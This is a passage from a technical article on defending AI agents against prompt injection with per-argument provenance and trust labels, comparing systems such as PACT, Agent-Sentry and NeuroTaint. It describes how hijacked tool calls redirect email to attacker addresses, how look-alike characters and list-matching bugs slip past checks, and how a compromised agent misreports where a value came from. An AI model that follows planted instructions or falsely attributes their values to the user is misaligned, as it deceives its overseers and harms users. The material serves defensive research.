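If the application mistakes the body of the summary email for a recipient, it requires the body to come from the user. If it mistakes the recipient for a body, it accepts an address from any source.

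| Mistake | Normal email | Hijacked email |
|---|---|---|
| The body gets the role of a recipient | blocked | blocked |
| The recipient gets the role of a body | sent | sent |

The user notices the first mistake as soon as the agent fails to send a summary. The second mistake doesn't block any legitimate email, so nobody has a reason to check the contract until an attack succeeds. It also affects every call to that tool, so an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

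A cautious default therefore makes sense when a role is unclear. Fan and colleagues measured the resulting loss of utility by giving PACT correct provenance labels and varying how much information it had about the arguments. Utility was 8.3% when PACT treated each call as a single unit, 58.3% with one threshold for all the arguments of a tool, and 100% with a role for each argument. PACT stopped every attack at all three levels, so missing role information reduced only its utility.

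A person can also review the draft contract before anyone uses the tool. Because roles rarely change, this takes far less attention than approving every email, and the reviewer can focus on arguments the program classified as content.

Review is harder for an argument named `query`, which can be search text, a filter or a database command, depending on the tool. PACT's strict treatment can block a harmless search whose wording came from a web page. Even a good description may not be enough to determine the role, because a database tool can accept commands to read a table and to delete it through the same argument. IntentFlow's syntax check can distinguish these commands. It blocks those that change the data or the database's structure, as well as attempts to attach a second query.

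### Matching a value to its source

The simplest way to find a value's source is to search for the same text in the user's request and the tool results. This works well for addresses, account numbers and file names, because agents usually copy them exactly. It works poorly for summaries, but an argument-level check seldom depends on a summary's source.

Exact matching still needs careful programming. An attacker can write an address with look-alike characters from another alphabet or insert invisible ones. IntentFlow converts such text to a standard form before searching. It also traces each item in a list separately and gives the whole list the label of its least trusted item. An earlier version of the test software compared lists as single strings, which let an attacker's address pass when it came after a legitimate one. Ameur and colleagues found this error by reading the logs of individual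 decisions, and fixed it.

Matching can also accept too much. IntentFlow's loose matching against the user's request accepts part of an address, so ager@company.com passes if the user typed manager@company.com. A developer can prevent this by requiring the complete address to match.

Agents also change values in predictable ways, for example by turning "next Friday" into a date. PACT applies rules to common changes and uses a language model to classify the arguments that remain unclear. When the classifier has low confidence, PACT assigns the lower trust label. The whole process correctly identified 77.4% of sources on the 20 tools.

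In the AgentDojo runs, Fan and colleagues found that provenance errors mainly affected tasks that put web material in an email. The most serious remaining problem was that some tool results got too high a trust label. This error has the same effect as a missed recipient, because an outside address can then meet a requirement that should have excluded it.

### Asking the agent where a value came from

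Because the agent wrote the call, an application can ask it for the source of each argument. *Agent-Sentry* (March 2026) adds two required fields for every argument to the tool descriptions. The agent lists the value's sources in one field and states in the other whether it copied the value, derived it from something else or generated it. The application removes these fields before running the tool.

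Agent-Sentry then decides whether to allow the call in up to three steps:

1. A classifier compares the pattern of tools and sources with earlier runs. It allows the call, blocks it or marks it as unclear.
2. For an unclear call, ordinary code looks up values such as recipients and account numbers in a list from earlier legitimate runs. It allows the call if the values are on the list, or if it can verify that they came from a trusted source.
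3. A language model judges any call that is still unclear, using the user's request and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

On the team's own benchmark of 5,380 recorded runs, the version with a trained classifier allowed 96.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 96.8% of attacks. On 670 runs from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, which the team hadn't used for training, it allowed only 64.4% of legitimate runs and blocked 90.9% of attacks. Many tasks in those benchmarks tell the agent to take a value such as an account number from a file, which is hard for the classifier to distinguish from an injection.

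The paper's abstract gives higher figures for these two benchmarks, 95.1% and 94.3%. They come from a version with hand-written detectors, which the team fitted and tested on the same runs. The paper defends this as a fair comparison with CaMeL and Progent, whose policies also draw on knowledge of the benchmark. On runs the team had held back, the same version's figures were 87.1% and 93.2%, which are a better guide to how it would handle new tasks.

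None of these results shows how often the agent names the right source. An agent that has followed a planted instruction may also misreport where the instruction's values came from. The prompt for Agent-Sentry's judge describes this as a known pattern, in which an agent takes a value from untrusted text but attributes it to the user's request.

Agent-Sentry can catch some false reports by checking the text. If the agent reports that attacker@evil.com came from the user, the application can find the address on the web page but not in the request. When an agent reports a value as derived or generated, there may be no matching text to check. The check would also pass an address that the user typed but that the agent chose because of the page.

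The paper acknowledges that its checks reduce the dependence on the agent's report without removing it. The team tested three styles of attack wording, and Agent-Sentry blocked between 90.8% and 92.3% of the attacks in each. But these were general injection styles, none designed to make the agent misreport its sources.

An application therefore can't rely on a possibly compromised agent to report where an argument's value came from. It can still let the report lower a trust label, but never raise one. If the agent reports that an address came from a web page, the application can label it external, but if the agent reports "user", the application should look for the address in the user's request. A false report can then, at worst, block a legitimate call.

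### Reconstructing sources after the run

NeuroTaint, the offline system that Cai and colleagues published in April 2026, doesn't rely on the agent's report. To connect an untrusted source to a consequential tool call, it tries the following methods, starting with the cheapest:

1. It adds a unique marker to each tool result and checks whether the marker appears in a later call.
2. It looks for shared strings of text.
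3. It compares the meanings of the source and the argument, using numerical representations of the two texts.
4. It repeats this comparison with short sections of the source, since a planted sentence may be a tiny part of a long page.
5. If it finds no connection in the text, it asks a language model whether the agent would have made the call without the source.

NeuroTaint also saves its labels with the agent's stored notes, so it can connect a tool call to a document the agent read days earlier.

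Of the 400 test scenarios, 200 contained a real connection. NeuroTaint found 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms in the other 200, for a precision of 92.1% and a recall of 93.5%.

| Evidence needed to find the connection | Scenarios | Found |
|---|---|---|
| The marker | 15 | 15 |
| Matching text | 45 | 45 |
| Similar meaning | 85 | 75 |
| Similar meaning in one section of a long source | 15 | 15 |
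| A change in the agent's decision | 40 | 37 |

Most misses involved text that the agent had paraphrased several times or retrieved from memory. Most false alarms came from arguments on the same topic as the source, or from facts the model could have produced without the source. Real logs would probably contain a smaller share of harmful connections than the benchmark, so a larger share of alarms would be false.

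The scores also depend on which model runs the agent. NeuroTaint's recall fell from 93.5% to 54.7% when Claude Opus 4.6 replaced GPT-4.1 mini. The drop may come from how the benchmark labels scenarios rather than from NeuroTaint missing more. The benchmark counts a scenario as containing a connection even if the model ignored the planted text and nothing reached the tool, and stronger models ignored the planted text more often.

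A developer can use such an audit to find a tool whose results are given too high a trust label, and correct the label before the next run.

### Attaching a label to one argument

The program that finds a value's source may not be the one that checks the call, so the two need a common format for labels. MCP messages have a field called `_meta` for additional information, and Microsoft uses it for labels in a 2026 prototype. In that format, the call for the summary email could look like this:

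```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "arguments": {
    "recipient": "boss@company.com",
    "body": "The page announces a new pricing plan..."
  },
  "_meta": {
    "com.github.ifc/labels": {
      "$": {
        "integrity": "untrusted",
        "confidentiality": "public"
      },
      "$.arguments.recipient": {
        "integrity": "trusted",
        "confidentiality": "public"
      }
    }
  }
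}
```

The `$` stands for the whole call, which is untrusted because the agent has read the page. The second entry gives the recipient its own label. The body has no entry, so it inherits the label of the whole call. A policy can then allow the email based on the recipient's label. Programs that don't support the labels can ignore them and handle the call as usual.

The format allows argument-level checks, but the application has to label the argument. GitHub's command-line assistant attaches only its context label, so its version of this call would contain only the `$` entry. The recipient would inherit "untrusted", and a policy that required a trusted recipient would block the email.

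Labels can also come back with a tool's results. GitHub's MCP server, which gives agents access to repositories, has an optional feature that does this. Microsoft's examples are the tools that retrieve files and issues:

| Source of the file or issue | Trust label | Confidentiality label |
|---|---|---|
| Public repository | untrusted | public |
| Private repository | trusted | private |

These labels depend on whether the repository is public or private, not on who wrote the text. In a public repository, a file that only the maintainers can change gets the same trust label as an issue from a stranger. In a private repository, a customer's complaint that an employee has pasted into an issue counts as trusted. The server also gives one label to the whole result, so an application can't use the label to separate an issue's date from its text.

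Microsoft has published a gateway for servers that don't return labels. This program sits between the agent and the server and adds the labels. For each tool, a developer has to describe the format of the results, write a function that assigns the labels, and write or choose a policy.

It takes less work to use the hints that some MCP tools already provide, such as whether a tool only reads data and whether it reaches outside systems. Microsoft suggests labelling the results of any tool that reaches outside systems as untrusted. But these hints describe the whole tool, so they can't identify which argument is the recipient.

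### When a tool has no label

In Microsoft's Agent Framework, developers choose which tools to label. Microsoft warns that the framework treats the results of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer adds a page-fetching tool and forgets to label it, text fetched from evil.com enters the conversation as trusted, so the framework's block on untrusted contexts doesn't apply.

Microsoft asks developers whether a stricter default should treat the results of unlabelled tools as untrusted. A developer who forgot to label the company directory would then see legitimate calls fail and have a reason to add the label. As with roles, the stricter default would make the mistake visible instead of leaving a hidden security problem.

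Distrusting unlabelled tools by default is more restrictive in a whole-call design, because a single unlabelled tool, even one that only returns the time, would make the context untrusted for the rest of the run. With argument-level labels, only the values that came from that tool would be untrusted.

Agent Framework's default is convenient for developers who are trying out the feature, because their existing tools keep working. Distrust by default is better for an agent that can send email or change files, and the developer can label the most frequently used internal tools first.

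### How errors add up over several arguments

PACT's published rates give a rough idea of how often every label in a call would be right. The automatic process gets a role right with a probability of 0.871 and a source right with a probability of 0.774. If all these errors are independent, both within an argument and between arguments, the probability that a call with n arguments has no wrong role or source is

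(0.871 × 0.774)ⁿ ≈ 0.674ⁿ.

Independence is a strong assumption. If one tool's results have the wrong label, every value from that tool is likely to be wrong too. The last column therefore gives the range that is possible if errors can cluster in any way:

| Arguments | All correct, if errors are independent | Possible range without that assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 65% to 77% |
| 2 | 45% | 29% to 77% |
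| 3 | 31% | 0% to 77% |
| 4 | 21% | 0% to 77% |

The summary email has two arguments, so if errors are independent of each other, more than half of such calls would contain at least one error. An error about the source of the body wouldn't affect the application's decision, because the body may come from any source. The decision depends only on the roles of the two arguments and the source of the recipient, and the probability that all three are right is 0.871² × 0.774, or about 59%.

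If a person has checked the two roles in advance, only the recipient's source can be wrong, and the figure rises to 77.4%. It is probably higher for an address the user typed, because the average also includes values that are harder to trace than an exact copy.
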